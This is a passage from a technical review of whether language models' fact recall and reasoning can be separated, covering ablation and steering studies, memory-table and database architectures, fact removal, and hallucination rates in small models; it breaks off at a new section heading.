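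A researcher could separate these explanations by rewriting an article to argue the opposite on several points, keeping its length and structure the same, and having a model summarise both versions. A model that draws on common opinion should make more mistakes about whichever version contradicts that opinion, while a model that is only bad at shortening text should do about equally badly on both.

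### Is dependence on prior knowledge a defect?

People also understand a text better when they know its subject. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) divided 64 junior high school pupils into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). The pupils silently read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it by moving figures and retold it in their own words. After another task, they summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance.

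The pupils who knew more about baseball did better on every measure. Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* quotes the researchers as saying that good readers who knew little about baseball recalled and summarised the game no better than poor readers who knew little. The study used one passage about one sport, with 16 pupils in each group, so it does not show that reading skill is unimportant in general. *Some context on context* (2020), on a site about the science of reading, warns that the usual interpretation encourages the idea that a knowledgeable reader need not read the text closely. Using a model to summarise an article from its title is an extreme case of that idea.

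The pupils had good reason to use what they already knew. An account of half an inning does not explain what an out is, and a reader who does not know cannot tell which events mattered. A model without such knowledge could not summarise the game either, however carefully it processed the words.

*SynthWorlds* removes a different kind of knowledge. Its method would rename the players and teams, but the game would still be baseball. The pupils who struggled knew too little about the game itself, and every model in *SynthWorlds* kept that kind of knowledge. Finding no gap in its reading test therefore does not contradict Recht and Leslie's result.

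Relying on stored knowledge is a defect only when it harms the answer. Knowing what an out is helps a model understand an account of a game. Knowing the real score of a famous game becomes a problem if the account gives a different score and the model reports the real one as the account's. If the account is wrong, a good summary can give the account's version and point out the discrepancy. GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% shows that simply trusting the text is no remedy, because a model that always defers to a document will also repeat its errors.

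### Separability in behaviour

GPT-5-mini's score of 90.1 on the invented world is the best evidence that reasoning can work without stored facts. The model combined up to four facts about people and places that it could not have known from training, and did at least as well as with familiar ones. For questions of this kind, with the articles supplied, reasoning and knowledge of particular things are separable in behaviour. The small losses in *MemoReason* and the larger ones in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* suggest that they are less separable when the answer requires more interpretation.

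A model that can work without stored facts may still be unable to ignore the ones it has. Even when GPT-5.2 had passages containing the answers and an instruction to use nothing else, its stored beliefs lowered its accuracy. A model summarising a famous novel from the full text is in a similar position, since it has both the text and its memory of the book.

None of these experiments tests the stronger claim that a model could reason without general knowledge. To test that, researchers would have to invent the game as well as the players, and supply the rules along with the account of play. If the model followed the play as well as it follows baseball, its reasoning would not depend on already knowing the game, though it would still need to know the language the rules were written in.

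## Whether recall and reasoning use different parts of the network

GPT-5-mini answered questions about an invented world as well as questions about the real one, but its scores don't show whether it used separate weights for recall and reasoning. To find out, researchers damage or alter part of a network and test what the model can no longer do.

### What an intervention can show

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main components. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A feed-forward block, which contains thousands of units called neurons, then transforms the information at each token separately. In a method called ablation, researchers switch off a head, a neuron or a whole layer by setting its output to zero, and then test the model again.

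If switching off some neurons lowers a model's score on capital cities by 20 points and its score on logic puzzles by one, those neurons might store facts, but recall might also just be more fragile than reasoning. The name of a capital has to be exactly right, whereas a model can guess half the answers to yes-or-no puzzles, so almost any damage might show up first in the capitals score. If switching off a different set of neurons then lowers the puzzle score by 20 points and the capitals score by one, fragility cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use the same argument about patients with different brain injuries. The researcher also needs to switch off the same number of neurons at random as a control.

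The idea that facts have their own place in the network predates most of these experiments, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises its history. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues argued that feed-forward blocks, especially in the lower and middle layers, work as a memory in which a pattern in the text retrieves an associated fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual stored facts by editing feed-forward weights in the middle layers. In 2023 other groups found that upper layers were important for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

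That picture now looks too simple, because attention also helps to store facts. *AI Engram* (2026) tried to make the small model Llama-3.2-1B forget a set of facts. It failed almost completely when it changed neither the weights that determine which tokens the attention heads draw on nor the "gate" weights of the feed-forward blocks.

### Layers, heads and neurons

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reported damage in both directions. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. A typical recall prompt asked for the capital of France. The reasoning prompts included puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, which require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences.

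Researchers identified layers, heads and neurons that were more active in recall than in reasoning, or the reverse, then switched them off or replaced their activity. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling randomly chosen sets of components of the same size lowered each by 2%.

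This is a double dissociation, but a weak one. With 30 prompts per task, a 15% drop is four or five questions. Some reasoning prompts also did not require reasoning. In one, the premises were that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the question was which continent Paris is in. A model that has stored this fact can answer without using the premises.

Fartale and colleagues ran their experiments on only the one Qwen model, and their conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The abstract nevertheless describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones. When they checked which layers consistently favoured one task, 15 layers between the 3rd and the 25th favoured recall. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 favoured reasoning, and two of those are at the start of the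 network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two tasks use partly different components than that reasoning happens in the deeper layers.

Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, also concluded that knowledge resides mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested the idea by removing layers from two open 8-billion-parameter models. Removing an early layer lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy at looking up a value in a set of key–value pairs by as much as 80 points, while removing later ones had little effect. For GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, several middle and deep layers were essential. Removing certain ones from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points, as did switching off certain single attention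 heads in layer 35.

These tests differed in how the model had to answer, as well as in the ability they required. For the lookup task, Song and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, while for GSM8K the model had to write out a solution. When they scored a set of exam questions by comparing probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed important, but when the model had to write its answers to the same questions, the middle and deep layers mattered too. Damage to a deep layer may therefore spoil any long answer, including a factual one. The lookup task is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of the world.

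Wang and colleagues studied 16 models on 24 benchmarks but made no interventions, so their results cannot show which components a task needs. In one part, they trained probes to predict the correct multiple-choice option from a model's activity before it answered, and compared them with a baseline of always choosing the most common option. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require facts, but by only 22 points on a biomedical test, 18 on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. In two other models, the probes did little better than the baseline on logic and mathematics.

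A likely reason is that a model can retrieve a fact immediately but has to work out a mathematical answer as it writes. The same weights could produce this difference in timing. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the lower layers' activity was close to zero. They found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt largely changed how the benchmarks ranked on this measure.

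Even when a probe can detect a difference, there may be no separate part to remove. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. More than 85% of the time, a probe could tell from a model's internal activity which of four subject areas a question belonged to. But none of the models' 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject area. By contrast, switching off the 2% of neurons most specific to Chinese made the models much worse at predicting Chinese text and hardly changed their performance on English. By this measure, the models have neurons specific to Chinese but none specific to biology, so their biology facts do not form a block that one could remove.

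### Removing weights that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memory in combinations of weights instead of in whole neurons or layers. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A "direction" in the weights is a combination of changes to many of them. If a small change in one direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss is sharply curved in that direction.

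For a single memorised passage, the loss is sharply curved in the directions that reciting it depends on. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that matter for many texts stay curved. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised passages and leave widely shared skills intact.

Merullo and colleagues applied this idea to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, in four steps:

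1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each feed-forward weight matrix W, they recorded the activity going in, *a*, and the gradient at the output, *g*, which measures how a change in the output would affect the loss.
2. They averaged these records into two matrices, A = E[*aa*ᵀ] and G = E[*gg*ᵀ]. They then broke A down into basic input patterns *v*ⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and G into basic output patterns *u*ᵢ with strengths λᵢ.
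3. They rewrote W as a sum of components, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern. The size of a component is *u*ᵢᵀW*v*ⱼ, and its average curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
4. They kept the components with the most curvature until these made up 60% of the total, set the rest to zero and rebuilt the matrix. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.

For example, if λ is 3 or 1 and μ is 4 or 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The component with curvature 12 alone makes up 60% of that total, so the edit would delete the other three.

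The method finds the components without a list of memorised passages, although the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit. The table shows some of the scores before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| TriviaQA, with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| TriviaQA, question only | 78.0% | 64.8% |
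| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K, maths problems in words | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Exact recitation of memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |

Across all the tests grouped this way, the model kept 95–106% of its original score in logic, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book questions and 66–74% in mathematics. The TriviaQA results are the most relevant to summaries. The model lost 13.2 points without the text but only 4.0 with it, so the edit damaged its recall of facts much more than its ability to find them in a document.

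The fall in arithmetic is harder to interpret. One problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked out 80 and 160 correctly, in the same words as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either would look flat in the average. If the second explanation is right, the edit removed part of the model's reasoning as well as its memories.

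The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed on the largest cities of countries but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The same comparison might help with arithmetic. If accuracy held up much better on sums that are common in the training data than on equally hard but rare ones, that would be evidence that the model had memorised the common sums.

Merullo and colleagues did not look for an edit that would harm logic and spare facts, so recall may be more fragile than logic. Almost any damage may impair recall of exact names and numbers, whereas a model can get half of the true-or-false answers right by guessing. Results from another method they tested count partly against this explanation. The method, which learns to suppress particular memorised passages, harmed the model's general prediction of text slightly more than their own edit did, yet it lowered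 closed-book TriviaQA by only 1.4 points and GSM8K by 6.5. The losses in recall and arithmetic therefore depended on which weights the researchers changed, as well as on the amount of damage.

A model that can no longer recall a fact may still have it in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), training a model only on new facts made its recall of old ones collapse, but recall returned as the same training continued. That training did not include the old facts, so they must have survived in the weights. Merullo and colleagues likewise do not claim to have erased anything completely, and expect further training could bring memorised text back.

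### A single direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed a model's activity instead of its weights. At each layer, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hong and colleagues recorded this activity at the end of each question, just before the model began to answer, and calculated:

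*r* = average activity for reasoning questions − average activity for recall questions

They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning questions included GSM8K, and the recall questions included PopQA. They also used MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and had GPT-4o score each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). In Llama 3 8B, these scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how far the model's activity lay along *r*.

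They then changed the activity while the model answered:

new activity = old activity + α × *r*

A positive α pushes the model towards its typical state for reasoning questions, and a negative α towards its typical state for recall questions. Hong and colleagues chose the strength of the push on separate validation questions and pushed in the direction that suited each task. Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions labelled reasoning and from 37.5% to 50.1% on those labelled recall. Most gains were much smaller. For example, Llama 3 8B rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA. Two of the 24 combinations of model and test did not improve.

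These experiments show that the direction affects answers, which a probe alone could not show, but they don't establish that recall and reasoning take place in different parts of the network. The direction could change how the model uses the same weights. Similarly, the familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect whether the model answers, but they don't store the answer.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays the same after further training. He used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, which agrees with Hong and colleagues. But a simple classifier using only the questions' words reached 96%, so the direction might reflect differences in vocabulary rather than a difference between reasoning and recall.

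Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. He recalculated the direction and compared it with the old one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.453 across the layers, with a low of 0.17. The new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, so the model had kept the distinction but represented it differently.

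A similarity of 0.453 means the direction changed only partly, since two random directions in this 1,024-dimensional space would usually have a similarity close to zero. Nabi also did not steer the model, so his results do not contradict the improvements that Hong and colleagues measured. They do show that a direction found in one version of a model may be a poor guide to another.

### Recall inside reasoning tests

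These studies all sort tasks into recall and reasoning, but many tasks need both. A word problem about a daily wage may require knowing how many days are in a week. Hong and colleagues found that programming tasks fell near the boundary between their two groups, which makes sense because a programmer has to remember commands and work out how to use them.

A model may also have memorised the answer to a reasoning problem. Hong and colleagues tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which takes problems from GSM8K and changes details such as the numbers. Pushing the models towards recall lowered their scores on the altered problems more than on the originals, and a slight push raised their scores on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may have seen GSM8K in training and answered some of it from memory.

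*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found stronger signs of this in the Qwen2.5 family. Resetting one group of layers in a smaller model reduced its correct answers from 15 to 1 on 38 problems that had apparently leaked into the training data. In a larger model, accuracy on a test with no leaked problems stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers altered. If they had used only the leaked problems, they could have wrongly concluded that those layers carried out mathematical reasoning.

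On multiple-choice questions, models can take another shortcut by recognising the right option. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply for every model they tested on SciQ and for most on MathQA. The models had apparently used this shortcut on many questions, including some labelled as reasoning.

### Larger models and different kinds of reasoning

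Most of these interventions used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights and enough computing power to repeat each test many times. Small models may be organised differently from large ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), disabling a single attention head stopped smaller models from reciting memorised text, but this may not work in a model a hundred times the size.

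Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated which neurons mattered most for distinguishing the two problems, took the top 0.1%, and replaced their activity on one problem with their activity on the other.

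Damaging the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in different areas. The pattern held for each area in both directions, so it is poorly explained by some tasks being easier to disrupt than others. Disabling the language neurons had the most specific effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, likewise found that language and arithmetic used largely separate components in five models.

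Neither study compared fact recall with reasoning. But Han and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no single part of the network for reasoning that could be separated from the facts, since mathematics and reasoning about people used mostly different neurons. Armstrong and colleagues found that mathematics shares neurons with code. Switching off the neurons most specific to code lowered scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, even though the problems were in English.

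These divisions may also be clearer in larger or more capable models. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that could not do the reasoning tasks. They found that language was separate from everything else, but the kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Results from small models could therefore understate the separation in large ones.

### Separability in the network

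Recall and reasoning are partly separable in the networks that researchers have tested. The best evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, whose edit harmed closed-book recall much more than logic or open-book answers. The evidence that reasoning can fail while recall survives is much weaker, because it depends on a few questions in the experiment by Fartale and colleagues. None of these experiments removed a conventional model's facts while keeping all of its reasoning, and the edit that came closest also lowered the model's score on word problems by a third. The two can be separated more sharply in a network built for it. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), switching off a separate built-in memory reduced a model's recall from 99.8% to 33%.

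A better test would apply Han and colleagues' method to both abilities in a large model. The recall questions could ask for real facts with no text supplied, and the reasoning questions could use *SynthWorlds*' invented names and supply all the necessary articles. Both could require the same kind of short written answer. If disabling one set of neurons harmed only recall and disabling another harmed only reasoning, the result would be hard to explain by differences in scoring, leaked problems or stored knowledge about the subjects.

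## Attempts to build models that reason with few stored facts

Developers who train a model from scratch can try to control what it stores, while researchers who edit a finished network have to work with whatever arrangement its training produced.

The main argument for building models that store few facts is efficiency, because a database or search engine can easily supply facts that would otherwise take up capacity in the weights. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a blog post published a few weeks before Karpathy wrote about the "cognitive core", reports a common belief that most of a language model's parameters store knowledge. It predicts that developers will move towards models that know less and reason better, and will use tools to supply the missing knowledge.

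Karpathy told Patel that the leading models of the time had about a trillion parameters, but that a cognitive core might need only a billion. He attributed the difference to the training data. A random page from the internet is mostly rubbish, he said, so a model has to be huge to compress it all, and most of that compression is memorising. He proposed using existing models to pick out the parts of the training text that teach thinking, and then training the small model to imitate a much better large one. When asked for an obscure fact, the small model would recognise that it lacked the answer and look it up.

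He would still leave the model a basic curriculum of common knowledge, because a model that had to look up every fact could not think anything through by itself.

### Less text and more worked problems

The model closest to Karpathy's suggested size, described in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train. Two modules, one fast and one slow, repeatedly revise its internal state. The fast module makes three updates, then the slow module makes one, and this cycle runs twice. Each of the eight updates uses half the main network's weights, so the model does about four times as much computation as it would in a single pass. The aim is to get more reasoning steps from the same number of weights.

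HRM-Text was also trained differently from most models, which first learn to predict every token in trillions of tokens of raw text. It trained on 40 billion unique tokens of instructions paired with responses, and learned to predict only the responses. The team removed long written-out reasoning from the examples because they wanted the model to reason internally.

The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of some other small open models. MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K does, and MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The last row gives the scores of a conventional network that the team trained on the same material with about the same amount of computation.

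| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 78.9 | 22.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |
| Conventional 1B network | 75.1 | 48.4 | 53.2 |

HRM-Text did best in mathematics and was in the middle on MMLU. The team sees this as a step towards "partially decoupling" factual coverage from reasoning, and suggests that later systems could pair a compact model like this one with an external store of facts, which HRM-Text lacks.

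The last row weakens the case that the two-speed design was the cause. A conventional network with the same training matched Llama 3.2 on MATH and came close on GSM8K, so much of the mathematical skill came from the training material and method. The new design added 9.5 points on GSM8K, 7.8 on MATH and 7.6 on MMLU. If it helped reasoning in particular, one would expect a smaller gain on MMLU.

It is also unclear how few facts HRM-Text stores. MMLU is a poor measure of recall, because a model can guess among the options and many of the questions need some reasoning. The team reported no closed-book test such as TriviaQA. The collection they drew the training text from also included 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia. The experiment shows that a model can get good at school mathematics without training on trillions of tokens, but the team didn't measure what the model had failed to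 learn about the world.

### Moving facts into a separate store

Another approach is to let the model have its facts but keep them away from the part that reasons. When an ordinary model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", it takes about six layers to work out who the phrase refers to. In the first layers, its activity at the last word represents a country, then a royal title, and only later a particular woman. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, regard this as a slow way of looking something up. Their team, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, added a lookup table called Engram to two of the network's layers. It works in four steps:

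1. At each token, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each short sequence into row numbers in a very large table. Training has filled the rows with numbers, as it does the other weights.
3. The network compares the retrieved rows with its current state and calculates a gate, α = σ(*h*·*k* ÷ √*d*). Here *h* is the state, *k* comes from the retrieved rows, both are rescaled to a standard size, *d* is their length, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.
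4. It multiplies the retrieved information by α and adds it to the state. If the rows do not fit the context, α is close to 0 and they have little effect.

To test the table fairly, the team trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many feed-forward blocks for each token. The Engram model replaced 17 of the 72 selectable blocks with a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

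| Test | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The Engram table improved reasoning more than recall, which is surprising for a memory. The team's explanation is that the table does some of the early layers' routine work, leaving more of the network for everything else. In support, they found that activity in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled activity in about layer 12 of the baseline. This is some of the best evidence for the engineering case, since the two models had the same size and training.

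The team then switched off the table in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original values, while scores on reading comprehension stayed at 81% to 93%. Most of the reading tests are multiple choice, so guessing would preserve part of those scores, but far less than 81%. The model evidently relies heavily on the table to recall facts, but not to read a supplied text. It is unknown whether reasoning would survive as well. The team concentrated on recall and reading because a model trained with a table behaves erratically without it, which could distort the results on more mixed tasks.

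Engram therefore separates recall from reading considerably, but it does not reduce what the model knows. The table is part of the weights, and its rows correspond to short strings of words, so nobody can open it and correct a date. In smaller models, prediction was best when the table took 20% to 25% of the parameters idle at any given token, and it got worse when the table took much more.

The table is practical because it can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on an expensive AI chip. When the team stored a 100-billion-parameter table there, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ran at most 2.8% slower.

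In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved facts out of the model's weights and into a database that people can read and edit. The model, since renamed the Limited Memory Language Model, fetches facts from this database. The researchers used a language model to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, turning statements such as Napoleon's date of birth into a query (Napoleon, birth date) and a value (15 August 1769). This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

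The new model then trained on the marked-up text with one change to the usual loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens), leaving out the tokens of retrieved values

Training therefore rewarded the model for writing the right query and for continuing sensibly after the answer, but never for predicting the answer. When the finished model writes a query, the software looks up the closest match and inserts its value into the context.

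The table shows results for versions with 382 million parameters. In the first test, the model writes short biographies, and the score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. In the second, the model completes factual statements, and an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five it writes.

| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same size and text | 14.0 | 52.0 |
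| Model with its database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database disabled | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The model performed nearly as well as one about 18 times its size when it had its database, and it still completed 38.5% of the statements without the database. It could guess some of those answers. For example, one test item requires the profession of an Indian born in 1968, and "actor" is a reasonable guess. But Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge stayed in the weights. Their markup covered only facts that could be written as a thing, a relation and a value, and a model can learn a lot from the rest of Wikipedia.

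The model did as well as its ordinary counterpart on five tests of language understanding, so moving the facts out of the model did no obvious harm. But those tests are easy by current standards, and the team did not test mathematics or long chains of reasoning. Models this small would probably have failed such tests with or without a database.

### Removing facts from a finished model

*Digital Metabolism* describes an attempt to train facts out of an existing model. The experiment used a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 15 facts about which country a city is in. The training rewarded the model for giving the country when the context stated it, and penalised it for doing so when the context did not. The training also changed the weights to stop a probe from identifying each fact from the activity in layer 20. A further training term kept the model's output close to the original's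 so that its language did not collapse.

The forgetting reduced recall of the 15 facts from 100% to 0%, and the model still answered every question correctly when it had the text. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, no better than guessing among 15 options. Training the model only to use supplied text had left recall at 95%.

The evidence for the larger claim, that forgetting facts frees capacity for logic, is very thin. It consists of sample answers to GSM8K problems, in which the altered model sets out its work under headings such as "Step 1". *Digital Metabolism* reports no GSM8K score for the model before or after it was altered, and in one sample the original model had already reached the right answer in fewer words. The paper concedes that the step-by-step style may be a side effect of the term that preserved the model's language. Fifteen facts are also a tiny fraction of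 what even this model stores, so forgetting them could hardly free much capacity.

### The knowledge a question takes for granted

Another sample problem is to work out what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The altered model's answer began with the fact that an hour has 60 minutes. This fact is not in the problem, so it came from the model's weights, and the model could not have set out the calculation without it.

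The simplest objection to a model without stored facts is that, like the pupils reading about baseball, it needs vocabulary and common knowledge to follow a question, and it is hard to say where these end and facts begin. Zhao and colleagues distinguish common knowledge, such as that everyone has a mother and a birthplace, from specific knowledge, such as the name of Napoleon's mother. They put only specific knowledge in their database. This division is sensible for biographies, but much of what an expert knows lies between the two.

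Looking things up also takes knowledge. Someone investigating nitrate in a river will check for leaking septic tanks only if they know that septic tanks can be a source. A model that lacked this fact could first search for common causes of nitrate pollution, but each extra search takes time, and the model has to be able to interpret the results. Karpathy allows for this problem by including a basic curriculum, but nobody has worked out how large it would have to be.

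Goedecke's objection, that a technique may depend on the examples a model learned it from, is harder to answer. When Ruis and colleagues traced answers back to training documents, they also checked whether those documents contained the answer. They ranked 5 million documents by influence and looked at the top 500 for each question. For the 40 factual questions, the answer appeared in those documents 55% of the time for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% of the time for one with 35 billion. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Computer code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for mathematics, and each document had less influence on its own than for the factual questions.

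This result supports arguments on both sides. If the models learned to calculate a slope from documents that demonstrate the method, a developer who filtered the training text too strictly could remove the skill along with the facts. The model has also stored the formula for a slope, just as it has stored the capital of France. But the influential documents were useful because they showed a procedure, and many different documents could show the same one, so a developer could presumably keep the demonstrations and drop most of the encyclopedic text. The study covered only simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, where the procedure is easy to tell apart from the facts, which is often not the case in law or medicine.

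*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the more optimistic reading. It trained models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text, which helped them learn later from language, code and mathematics. Some of the groundwork for reasoning can therefore come from material that contains no facts about the real world. The models still trained on ordinary data afterwards, so the experiment does not show that ordinary data is unnecessary.

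### Closed-book errors in small models

A model with few stored facts is safe to use only if it recognises what it doesn't know. No published test has measured this in the experimental models above, but ordinary small models give some idea. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models that differ mainly in size, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The table gives results from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), with both models at their highest reasoning setting for the first two tests. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions and PersonQA of questions about people. The models had no web access for either.

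| Test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% |
| PersonQA, correct | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The smaller model was nearly as good as the larger one at mathematics, but only at the highest setting. At the lowest, it scored 37.1% on AIME, compared with 50.4% for the larger model. On SimpleQA it gave fewer than half as many correct answers and was wrong more often. OpenAI expected this, writing that smaller models have less world knowledge and "tend to hallucinate more".

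That explanation combines how many facts a model has stored with how it responds when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual recall, separates the two by defining the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. By that measure, the smaller model's rate on SimpleQA was 91.4 ÷ 93.3, or 98%, and the larger one's was 94%. On PersonQA, the smaller model had the lower rate, 63% against 70%. The smaller model was not consistently more likely to guess, so it made more errors on both tests mainly because it had stored fewer of the answers.

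Other comparisons also suggest that a model's tendency to guess depends on more than its size. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave more wrong answers than the 9-billion version (58.2% against 44.0%). The 3-billion version of Qwen2.5, however, gave fewer wrong answers than the 7-billion version (54.6% against 61.6%) because it declined more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are similar in size, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the subjects and Gemma on 58.7%, because Gemma hardly ever declined.

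The same model can decline to answer at very different rates on different tests. The smaller gpt-oss model declined about 2% of the SimpleQA questions but 56% of those in *KGHaluBench*. Developers can train models to decline more often, but this also reduces correct answers. One method in *Do I Really Know?* cut the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers from 54.6% to 8.0% and its correct answers from 28.0% to 9.0%.

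### Separability in design

Developers can build a model that stores fewer facts, or keeps many of them separately, without obvious harm to its other abilities. The database model is the strongest evidence for the first approach, and Engram for the second. Neither has been shown to reason at a high level without the facts. The Engram team published no reasoning scores with the table switched off, and the database models were too small for hard problems. HRM-Text reasons well for its size, but how much it can recall is unknown.

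No one has built a model that reasons with no stored facts, and the babysitting problem suggests that such a model could not understand even the first line of a question. A cognitive core would have to keep common knowledge and procedures, and look up names, dates and plots when it needed them. It would also have to be trained to look facts up or abstain. If someone asked it to summarise *Dracula* and the lookup failed, having few stored facts would not by itself stop it from inventing a plot.

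## How step-by-step reasoning recovers stored facts and how it invents them

Models can use reasoning to recall facts they have stored, although the plan for a cognitive core treats recall and reasoning as separate jobs. Many current models write out their reasoning at length, often hidden from the user, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so the answer can build on it. That obviously helps with a mathematical problem, but it is less clear why it should help with a question like "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?", where there is nothing to deduce.

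### The same model with reasoning on and off
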